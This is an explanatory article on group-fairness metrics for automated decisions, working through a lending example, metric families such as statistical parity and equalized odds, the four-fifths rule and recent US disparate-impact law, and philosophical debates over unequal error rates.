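# Group-fairness metrics and whether they carry over from one population to another

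## What a group-fairness metric compares

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, waits for trial in jail, receives a treatment or gets an interview. A group-fairness metric measures how differently a model treats groups of people, such as women and men, or residents of richer and poorer neighbourhoods. To compute one, an auditor chooses a statistic, such as the share of applicants a bank approves, calculates it for each group, and compares the results.

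*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes group fairness as the dominant approach to measuring algorithmic fairness. It attributes this popularity partly to easy computation and partly to a resemblance to the law of indirect discrimination, which concerns neutral-looking rules that put one group at a particular disadvantage. The resemblance is limited because, although a statistical gap between groups can shift the burden of proof onto the decision-maker under European Union law, a court still has to judge whether the disadvantage is "particular" and whether a legitimate aim justifies it. The main rival approach, individual fairness, requires that similar people receive similar treatment, so it needs an agreed measure of similarity, which people can rarely supply.

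### One lender, two groups

Suppose a bank is deciding on loan applications. Each applicant belongs to a group, A. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if the applicant would default. The decision, D, is 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. The bank cannot know Y when it decides, so it computes a score, R, and approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. The score is usually an estimate of the probability of repayment, based on information such as income and credit history. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) use the same coding for loans in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

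Sorting applicants by decision and outcome produces a four-cell table called a confusion matrix. The counts below are for two invented groups of 1,000 applicants each. The base rate, which is the share of applicants who would repay, is 50% in group 1 (500 people) and 20% in group 2 (200 people).

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved (D = 1)** | True positives (TP): 400 in group 1, 160 in group 2 | False positives (FP): 100 in group 1, 160 in group 2 |
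| **Refused (D = 0)** | False negatives (FN): 100 in group 1, 40 in group 2 | True negatives (TN): 400 in group 1, 640 in group 2 |

Each basic rate is a fraction of some set of these people, and most confusion about fairness metrics comes from losing track of which set. The second column of the next table shows the set, so it is the one to read first.

| Rate | Among whom (the denominator) | Share who... | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 |
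|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all applicants | get approval | (TP + FP) / all | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | people who would repay | get approval | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False negative rate | people who would repay | get a refusal | FN / (TP + FN) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | people who would default | get approval | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
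| True negative rate | people who would default | get a refusal | TN / (FP + TN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | approved applicants | would repay | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False discovery rate | approved applicants | would default | FP / (TP + FP) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| False omission rate | refused applicants | would repay | FN / (FN + TN) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Negative predictive value | refused applicants | would default | TN / (FN + TN) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
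| Accuracy | all applicants | get the decision that matches their outcome | (TP + TN) / all | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The TPR and the false negative rate add up to one, as do the PPV and the false discovery rate. If two groups are equal on one rate in a pair, they are also equal on the other.

Three auditors could disagree about this bank even if their arithmetic is correct. The first looks at creditworthy applicants and finds that the bank approves 80% of them in both groups. The second compares overall approval rates and finds a gap of 18 percentage points. The third looks at approved loans and finds that 80% of borrowers in group 1 repay, compared with 50% in group 2.

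The base rates explain the disagreement. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give the two formulas that connect the rates, where p is a group's base rate:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

PPV = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

For group 2, the first formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the second gives 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50. Both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so the gaps must come from the difference in p.

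The accuracies are equal because TPR and 1 − FPR both happen to be 0.80. Accuracy is p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), where p is the base rate, so p drops out when TPR and 1 − FPR are equal. If the FPR had been 0.10 in both groups, accuracy would have been 0.85 in group 1 and 0.88 in group 2.

The denominator of the TPR is easy to get wrong. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's web guide *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* gives the correct formula but describes the TPR in words as the "percentage of applicants who are granted a loan and will repay". Taken literally, that is a share of all applicants, which is 40% in group 1 and 16% in group 2. A reader who computed the TPR that way would report a large gap between the groups, although their TPRs are equal.

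The example also assumes that the lender knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A real bank never finds out, so the bottom row of the first table is missing from its records. The Philadelphia Fed researchers had to estimate those outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem, known as selective labels, in decisions about jail before trial, where a person in detention has no opportunity to be re-arrested. A bank can compute selection rates and PPV from its own records, but the TPR, the FPR, the false omission rate and accuracy depend on estimates of whether refused applicants would have repaid.

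### When the positive decision is the harmful one

"Positive" is only a label for the value 1. In the pretrial case, as Mitchell and colleagues code it, Y = 1 means that the person would be re-arrested if released, and D = 1 means that the judge detains them. A high selection rate is therefore bad for a group, and a false positive is someone who is detained but would not have been re-arrested. In lending, the applicant with the most obvious complaint is a false negative, someone who would have repaid a loan but was denied one.

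The coding varies even within lending. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, warns that analysts who predict default often call default the positive class, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives. In the example, the swap would be hard to notice from the error rates, because TPR and FPR would still be 0.80 and 0.20 in both groups. PPV, however, would become the share of refused applicants who would default, which is 0.80 in group 1 and 0.94 in group 2. The group with the lower PPV under the old coding would therefore have the higher PPV under the new one.

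Specialists also confuse which people a metric covers. Mitchell and colleagues define D = 0 as a refused loan, so the metrics that condition on D = 0 cover refused applicants, but they illustrate those metrics with people who were granted a loan. The same mismatch appears in a later survey, *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024).

### Five families of metrics

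Salazar and colleagues divide fairness metrics into five families. Their survey is about federated learning, in which many organisations train one model together without sharing their data, but the five families work for any system that makes yes-or-no decisions.

Unconditional metrics compare everybody in one group with everybody in another. The usual criterion is statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates. Metrics conditioned on the outcome compare only people who had the same outcome. Equality of opportunity requires equal TPR, and equalized odds requires equal TPR and equal FPR. Metrics conditioned on the decision compare only people who received the same decision, and the best-known criterion is predictive parity, which requires equal PPV. Performance-based metrics compare the system's overall performance in each group, measured by accuracy or the F1-score, which balances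 TPR against PPV. Loss-based metrics compare each group's average loss, the penalty for error that a model is trained to reduce. Engineers mostly use these metrics while training a model, though some researchers also report them when evaluating one.

The bank in the example satisfies equalized odds and equal accuracy but violates statistical parity and predictive parity. Whether the two groups have equal average loss depends on how loss is defined. If each wrong decision counts as 1 and each right one as 0, the average loss is the error rate, which is 0.20 in both groups. But many losses depend on the scores themselves, and the four cells do not show how far above or below the cut-off anyone scored.

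In a rival division, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce the dozens of published criteria to independence, separation and sufficiency, which correspond to conditioning on nothing, on the outcome, and on the decision or score. This scheme is neater and states each criterion for scores as well as decisions, but it is harder to use for cataloguing because accuracy fits none of the three criteria. Grazioso and colleagues, who base their own taxonomy on it, give equal accuracy a separate row.

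### The average benefit behind the first three families

The unconditional, outcome-conditioned and decision-conditioned metrics share one formula. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, derive them all from the average benefit that a decision system brings to the people it decides about:

E[V | J = j, A = a]

E stands for the average. V is the benefit to one person. It may depend on both the decision and the outcome, so specifying V means choosing four numbers, one for each combination of decision and outcome. J determines which people in each group are compared. It can be the outcome Y, the decision D, or nothing, in which case everyone is included. Baumann and colleagues call J the "claim differentiator" because they assume that people with the same value of J have an equal claim to the benefit. Simple choices of V and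 J give the standard rates.

| Benefit V | J | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if approved, 0 if refused | nothing | selection rate |
| 1 if approved, 0 if refused | Y = 1 | TPR |
| 1 if approved, 0 if refused | Y = 0 | FPR |
| 1 if the person would repay, 0 if not | D = 1 | PPV |
| 1 if the person would repay, 0 if not | D = 0 | false omission rate |

The TPR of group 2, for instance, is an average over the 200 people who would repay. Each of the 160 with an approved loan counts as 1 and each of the other 40 counts as 0, so the average is 0.80.

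The formula is useful because it makes assumptions explicit. According to Baumann and colleagues, a regulator who demands equal TPR for men and women in lending assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who gets one, that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, and that what happens to defaulters can be ignored. Each assumption is open to dispute. The Philadelphia Fed guide notes that default can bring aggressive debt collection and a damaged credit score, so an approved loan may leave the borrower worse off.

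The choice of V can greatly change the comparison. Suppose V is +1 for a borrower who repays, −1 for one who defaults, and 0 for an applicant who is refused. The average benefit is then (400 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.30 in group 1 and (160 − 160) / 1,000 = 0 in group 2, even though group 2's selection rate is about two thirds of group 1's. These values are invented, but so, in a sense, are the ones and zeros behind the selection rate. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) adopts the general formula because it allows the same decision to help one person and harm another. For example, a drug with severe side effects can help a patient who has the disease and harm one who doesn't.

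### Metric, criterion, tolerance and population

A metric is the number that measures how far groups differ on the chosen statistic, such as the 0.18 difference between the bank's two selection rates. (Wilms and Heitz use "metric" for the rate within each group and call the gap a "fairness score".) A criterion requires the statistic to be equal across groups, so that the gap is zero. Real systems almost never meet a criterion exactly, so an auditor also needs a tolerance, the largest departure from equality that still passes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write it as a small amount of slack around the equality. The bank passes with a tolerance of 0.20 on the difference in selection rates and fails with a tolerance of 0.10.

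An auditor can choose a sensible metric and still apply a bad threshold. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) study audits of decisions about people in different places, using a measure that compares pairs of similar individuals. They note that even a fair system will score above zero by chance, and that how far above depends on the geography of the population being audited. They conclude that auditors should standardise the procedure for setting the threshold and let its value vary.

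All of these quantities belong to a particular population. The bank's figures describe only the people who applied to it, at one cut-off. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy a criterion among applicants even when discrimination in earlier screening has affected who could apply. The source population is the one in which someone measured a metric, and the target population is the one to which they want to apply the result. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a hospital that checks a diagnostic model on data from 2019 patients, the source, and still uses it on 2023 patients, the target, after the disease has become much more common in one demographic group. Two populations can also differ in the sizes of their groups, in the mix of people's features or in what those features imply about the outcome, and a metric that stays the same under one of these changes may change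 under another.

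## Unconditional metrics: comparing how often each group is selected

Statistical parity requires the selection rate, P(D = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a. The bank's rates of 0.50 and 0.32 do not meet this requirement. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, lists "disparate impact" among the other names for statistical parity. That name is unfortunate because a disparate-impact claim in American law has several steps, and showing a gap in selection rates is only the first.

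A stricter version applies to scores and requires the share of people who score above z to be equal across groups for every z. A bank with equal approval rates at today's cut-off may have unequal rates after it raises the cut-off. If the stricter version holds, approval rates are equal at any cut-off the bank applies to all groups.

To compute selection rates, an auditor needs to know only each applicant's group and the decision they received. The auditor doesn't have to find out whether a refused borrower would have repaid, wait to see how a new employee performs, inspect the model, or agree with its owner about what a good outcome is. Regulators, journalists and plaintiffs' statisticians therefore often start with selection rates. Group membership is usually harder to obtain than the decision, and many organisations record it only because a rule requires it.

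### Comparing like with like

The bank might answer that group 2 has lower incomes and that a lender may properly consider income. Conditional statistical parity allows for this. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) describes it as an extension of statistical parity that lets a set of legitimate features affect the decision. If L stands for those features, P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a) must be equal across groups for each value l. When L is income, the metric compares selection rates across groups among people at the same income level.

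The result then depends on what L includes. The table divides the bank's 2,000 applicants in two ways, using invented counts that add up to the same totals.

| Applicants compared | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 of 1,000 (0.50) | 320 of 1,000 (0.32) |
| Higher income | 450 of 750 (0.60) | 180 of 300 (0.60) |
| Lower income | 50 of 250 (0.20) | 140 of 700 (0.20) |
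| Long credit history | 350 of 500 (0.70) | 230 of 500 (0.46) |
| Short credit history | 150 of 500 (0.30) | 90 of 500 (0.18) |

For the same 2,000 bank decisions, the gap disappears when we use income as the legitimate feature but remains in both rows when we use length of credit history instead.

A breakdown can reverse the direction of a gap. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but women tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Of 85 departments, only four showed a bias against women and six showed one against men. Such findings are fragile when subgroups are small, and an auditor who tests 85 unbiased departments at the usual 5% level should expect about four false alarms.

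Statistics alone can't settle whether department belongs in L. Comparing applicants within departments seems fair if women freely chose the competitive ones, but it would hide part of the discrimination if the university had steered them away from the others. Income raises the same difficulty wherever employers have underpaid one group.

Conditional parity also becomes empty in the extreme case where the bank's model never uses group membership and the bank declares every feature the model does use to be legitimate. Two applicants with identical features then always get the same decision, so the model satisfies the criterion automatically, however bad its features are. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a long list of legitimate features, particularly if the organisation under audit wrote it.

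### The four-fifths rule and the impact ratio

The best-known tolerance for statistical parity comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. The bank's ratio is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64, which fails the rule.

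The bank could pass by approving 80 more people in group 2, which would raise that group's rate to 0.40. It could also pass by refusing 100 more people in group 1, which would give the same ratio (0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80) but help nobody in group 2. Because the rule uses a ratio, selection rates of 2% and 1% fail it even though they differ by only one percentage point.

The Guidelines present the 80% mark as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people. Fairlearn objects to machine-learning researchers declaring a model fair once its ratio exceeds 0.80. In employment law, a ratio below that mark only helps to open a case, and the plaintiff must still show that the employer's practice caused the gap. Fairlearn argues that the number has no validity outside that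 setting. Because the rule covers hiring and promotion, not loans, the bank's "fail" means only that its ratio is below 0.80 and is not a legal finding.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The audit is sometimes based on other employers' data. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. For tools that select candidates, this is the category's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected category, so the bank would again get 0.64.

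Many tools give candidates a score and leave the selection to a recruiter. For these, the city replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. This can produce a very different impact ratio. The bank approved 820 of its 2,000 applicants, whereas 1,000 people score above the median (if there are no ties). The ratio therefore depends on which group the next 180 people belong to. If all of them belong to group 2, each group has 500 people above the median and the impact ratio is 1.00. If all of them belong to group 1, the counts are 680 and 320 and the ratio is 0.47. An impact ratio calculated at the median is therefore weak evidence of what the ratio would be if a recruiter interviewed only the top tenth.

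### US disparate-impact law in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is a federal guideline attached to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. By late 2026, the guideline and the statute were in very different positions. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court read Title VII to prohibit some practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group, even if the employer did not intend this. Congress set out the steps of such a claim in 1991, and none of them includes an 80% threshold. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

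The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The most far-reaching step for employers was the Office of Legal Counsel's June 9, 2026 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Addressed to the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), it concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race.

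The opinion leaves Title VII in place but interprets it narrowly. Under its reading, tests and background checks are presumptively job-related, and only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination can create liability. A ratio of 0.64 would therefore carry little weight by itself, although the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help to prove intent. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that a group of former agency leaders disputes this reasoning. They argue that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the statute as enforceable as written, and that the department relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion is the executive branch's legal position, and courts are free to reject it.

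The Office of Personnel Management, which writes the rules for federal hiring, removed references to the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) in July 2026 but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The EEOC plans to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. Other agencies have their own copies of the Guidelines, and the eCFR still included the Labor Department's version in June 2026.

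Rescission would not repeal disparate-impact law. The EEOC (2026) states that its power to issue binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. Employers, however, would lose the standard method of proving that a test is job-related. They would also lose some reassurance from the four-fifths rule, since an employer with a ratio of 0.85 could no longer cite an EEOC guideline that generally accepts that figure.

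The EEOC also plans to drop the requirement that employers keep records that allow selection to be analyzed by race, sex and ethnicity. This proposal is less prominent but could matter more for measurement, because without records of each person's group and whether they were selected, an outside auditor may be unable to compute selection rates.

In lending, too, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Bureau has since eliminated or narrowed three of the regulation's protections, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued over the changes on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according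 to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Some states are moving the other way. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it forces lenders into race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same month, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A company operating nationwide may thus face a state regulator who compares selection rates and a federal one who regards the practice as suspect.

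### Should selection rates be equal?

Much of the case for statistical parity comes from distrust of recorded outcomes. Suppose managers at a firm rate women's work below equally good work by men, and the firm trains a hiring model on those ratings. A model that reproduces the managers' judgement perfectly has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 for both sexes, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it still hires too few women. Selection rates would reveal the gap because they don't depend on the ratings. Predictive policing raises a related worry, since an area can have a high recorded crime rate partly because police patrol it heavily.

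Other defenders value access for its own sake. Jobs and loans give people experience and a credit history, so a group that rarely gets them will keep looking unqualified. This argument can hold even if the records are accurate, as long as the differences they describe are unjust or a decision-maker should at least not add to them. According to Fairlearn, statistical parity may measure nothing useful about fairness when the records are accurate and the underlying differences are not unjust.

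The obvious objection is that the metric ignores qualification. If the bank could foresee every repayment and approved exactly the people who would repay, its selection rates would be 0.50 and 0.20. The ratio would be 0.40, which is worse than the 0.64 from its imperfect model. To reach parity by raising group 2's rate to 0.50, the bank would have to approve 500 people in a group where only 200 would repay. At least 300 borrowers would default, which could harm them.

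Defenders can reply that a gap in selection rates should raise a question, not settle it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes this position on AI hiring tools in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defending disparate-impact law as a way to find out whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A test that does so can be upheld despite a large gap. This seems the right answer to the objection, but defenders who give it concede that settling the question takes evidence about job performance, which selection rates cannot provide.

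A second objection, which Fairlearn takes from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, is that a careless or hostile decision-maker can satisfy the criterion. Suppose the bank approves 320 people in each group. It chooses carefully in group 1, where 256 repay, and at random in group 2, where only about 64 repay. The selection rates are identical, but the bank's records now make lending to group 2 look like a mistake.

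The reply is that a bank has little reason to do this. Baumann and colleagues note the established result that under statistical parity, conditional or not, a decision-maker who wants the most benefit should set a separate cut-off for each group and select everyone above it. The bank then lends to the highest-scoring people in each group. But this defence assumes that the scores are about equally informative in both groups, and it doesn't help detect a bank that chooses carelessly anyway.

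Separate cut-offs also treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. In 1991, Congress prohibited different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, in the same act that set out the disparate-impact claim. Discarding a test's results can be unlawful too. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled against the city. The Court held that a significant gap in pass rates did not justify the decision without strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

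## Outcome-conditioned metrics: comparing people whose outcomes are the same

The bank with perfect foresight, which fails statistical parity, passes any test that compares repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters. Equal opportunity requires the TPR, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), to be the same for every group, and predictive equality requires the same of the FPR, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). Equalized odds requires both, so once we know whether an applicant would repay, knowing their group doesn't help us predict the decision.

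Predictive equality is also called "false positive error rate balance" (*The Fairness Field Guide*, 2022). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the names "equal opportunity" and "equalized odds" to machine learning, but the ideas are much older. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to research on educational and employment tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1973 Nancy Cole defined fair selection as an equal TPR in every subgroup, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal TPR together with equal true negative rates, which is equalized odds. The field then largely dropped the subject. Cole wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

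Outcome-conditioned metrics also have versions for scores. Balance for the positive class requires people with Y = 1 to have the same average score in every group, and balance for the negative class requires this of people with Y = 0. Groups with equal average scores can still have different approval rates. If every repayer in group 1 scores 0.6, while half the repayers in group 2 score 0.4 and half score 0.8, the averages match, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves all the repayers in group 1 and only half of those in group 2. Hardt and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in every group. Any cut-off that the bank applies to everyone then satisfies equalized odds.

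### ROC curves and separate cut-offs

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a score's TPR against its FPR at every possible cut-off. At the highest cut-off the bank approves nobody, so both rates are 0, and at the lowest it approves everybody, so both are 1. The curve for a score with no predictive value follows the diagonal between those two points. The curve for a good score bends towards the top left corner, where the bank approves all the repayers and none of the defaulters.

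Each group has its own curve. Suppose our bank switches to a cheaper score, running from 0 to 100, that is worse at recognising repayers in group 2. These are invented points on the two curves:

| Cut-off | FPR in both groups | TPR in group 1 | TPR in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With a single cut-off of 60, the bank satisfies predictive equality but has a TPR gap of 0.20. It can achieve equal opportunity by lowering group 2's cut-off to 50, which brings both TPRs to 0.80. Group 2 has 200 repayers and 800 defaulters, so the lower cut-off adds 40 loans to repayers and 160 to defaulters. The FPRs are now 0.20 and 0.40, so the bank no longer satisfies predictive equality.

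Equalized odds is harder because both groups must end up at the same point on the graph, and group 2's curve runs below group 1's. No cut-off for group 2 gives an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.80. The bank can instead equalize the groups by making its decisions in group 1 worse. It could approve everyone in group 1 who scores above 70 and hold a lottery that gives loans to one in nine of the rest. The lottery raises group 1's TPR from 0.55 to 0.60 and its FPR from 0.10 to 0.20, which matches group 2 at a cut-off of 60. Compared with the single cut-off, 100 creditworthy people in group 1 lose their loans and nobody in group 2 gains one. Philosophers call the complaint against equalizing in this way the levelling-down objection, and Baumann and colleagues list it among the main limitations of metrics that demand equality.

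Error rates can also differ when the two groups' curves coincide. At a single cut-off, one group may be further along the shared curve than the other, usually because more of its members have high scores. Separate cut-offs can then make the groups' error rates exactly equal without a lottery. An auditor who sees a gap should therefore look at the curves before choosing a remedy, since a better score is needed only if one group's curve is lower.

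Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose by satisfying different fairness metrics, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group and serious delinquency on any account as the bad outcome. They imagined a lender that profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. A single cut-off kept 99.3% of the profit available from the best separate cut-off for each race, but creditworthy black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, which depend on the 82% figure and on the lender having no other costs. Separate cut-offs by race also raise the same legal problem as under statistical parity.

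### The case for conditioning on the outcome

An applicant who was refused a loan but would have repaid it wants to know whether an equally creditworthy person in the other group would have had a better chance of approval. Comparing the groups' TPRs answers that question on average, while the overall approval rate is of little use to the applicant.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, propose the principle that equally deserving people should have the same expected benefit whatever socially important group they belong to. "Deserving" can stand for need, effort or innocence, depending on one's theory of justice. The principle yields equalized odds when the decision itself is the benefit or harm and the outcome is what justifies treating people differently. In their example, courts convict 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent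 white men. They expect most people to find this unfair even after learning that race did not cause the gap, as long as its actual cause is reliably associated with race.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. If a score predicts poorly in a small group, a lender with a single cut-off can ignore the problem, while more of the group's creditworthy members are refused loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in that group as in others, so it loses money until it finds better ways to tell them apart from defaulters. This seems right about the lender, but it leaves out the 160 extra people in the example who borrow and default. Sharad Goel makes the general point in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that requiring equal error rates can harm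 the groups it is meant to protect.

### Do unequal error rates have to be unfair?

Most of the philosophical debate goes back to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. This property usually conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, although *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) describes a weaker form that doesn't.

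Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that ProPublica's comparison has no direct bearing on fairness. Suppose a teacher grades two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct, with 2 mistakes among 10 Bs in section 1 and 4 among 20 in section 2. So 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A (10%) get a B in section 1, compared with 4 of 10 (40%) in section 2.

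Filbert, one of the four, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have read the same paper in the same way and a B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong. Long concludes that if nobody in the group with the higher error rate has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint of unfairness based on that rate. Fairness then depends on whether decision-makers weigh the two kinds of error properly when they set the cut-off. Proper weighing can justify separate cut-offs, for instance if jail before trial does more damage to black defendants, but the reason is then the size of the harm, not base rates.

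In Long's example, 18 of the 20 As in section 1 are correct but only 6 of the 10 in section 2, so the grades as a whole are not equally reliable. Loi and colleagues remove this difference by changing the case to 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, with As and Bs that are each right two thirds of the time in both groups. In their version, the teacher gives an A to 3 Buddhists and 300 Muslims. Only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who deserve an A get one, compared with 200 of the 201 deserving Muslims. A teacher who ignored the papers and graded by religion would give almost the same grades. Long accepts that equally reliable predictions are not enough for fairness, and could object that the teacher's grades are inaccurate. But they are equally inaccurate for both groups, and the Buddhist students still seem to have a complaint as Buddhists.

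The disagreement is about what to hold fixed when calculating Filbert's risk of error. Long holds fixed what the decision-maker could know, which gives a risk of 20%, while Loi and colleagues hold fixed what the student deserved, which gives 40%. Long grants that Loi and colleagues' approach makes sense when the decision-maker already knows who qualifies and has to ration places among them, as in a lottery. When nobody knows who qualifies, equalising the odds means treating people with the same estimated risk differently.

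Long also points out that the criterion can have strange implications. If a city gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, equal FPRs would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would receive the money. Loi and colleagues accept a similar consequence in their own example, a scheme that pays children to stay in school. They admit it is counterintuitive but answer that every available criterion has some counterintuitive result.

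Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and gives a case in which base rates are equal. Everyone holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance exceeds 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. If the coins land in line with their labels, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The score versions of these metrics are also violated, because people whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B. These differences arise because room B's coins are closer to 50% and so harder to predict. The algorithm never uses the room and has treated nobody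 unfairly.

This shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but it may tell us less about lending. The label on a person's coin gives that person's own chance, whereas a credit score is inferred from how other people with similar records behaved. *People are not coins*, a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, concludes that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a related reply by Grant, who calls the problem "evidentiary unfairness". Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default, so a poor person who would repay has trouble proving it. Past disadvantage can make a group hard to predict, which is not the case for room B.

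*Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) tries to resolve the conflict between criteria by comparing matched people who are alike in everything relevant except their group. Critics object that race cannot be neatly separated from income, neighbourhood and the other traits used for matching. Choosing the legitimate features in conditional statistical parity raises the same difficulty.

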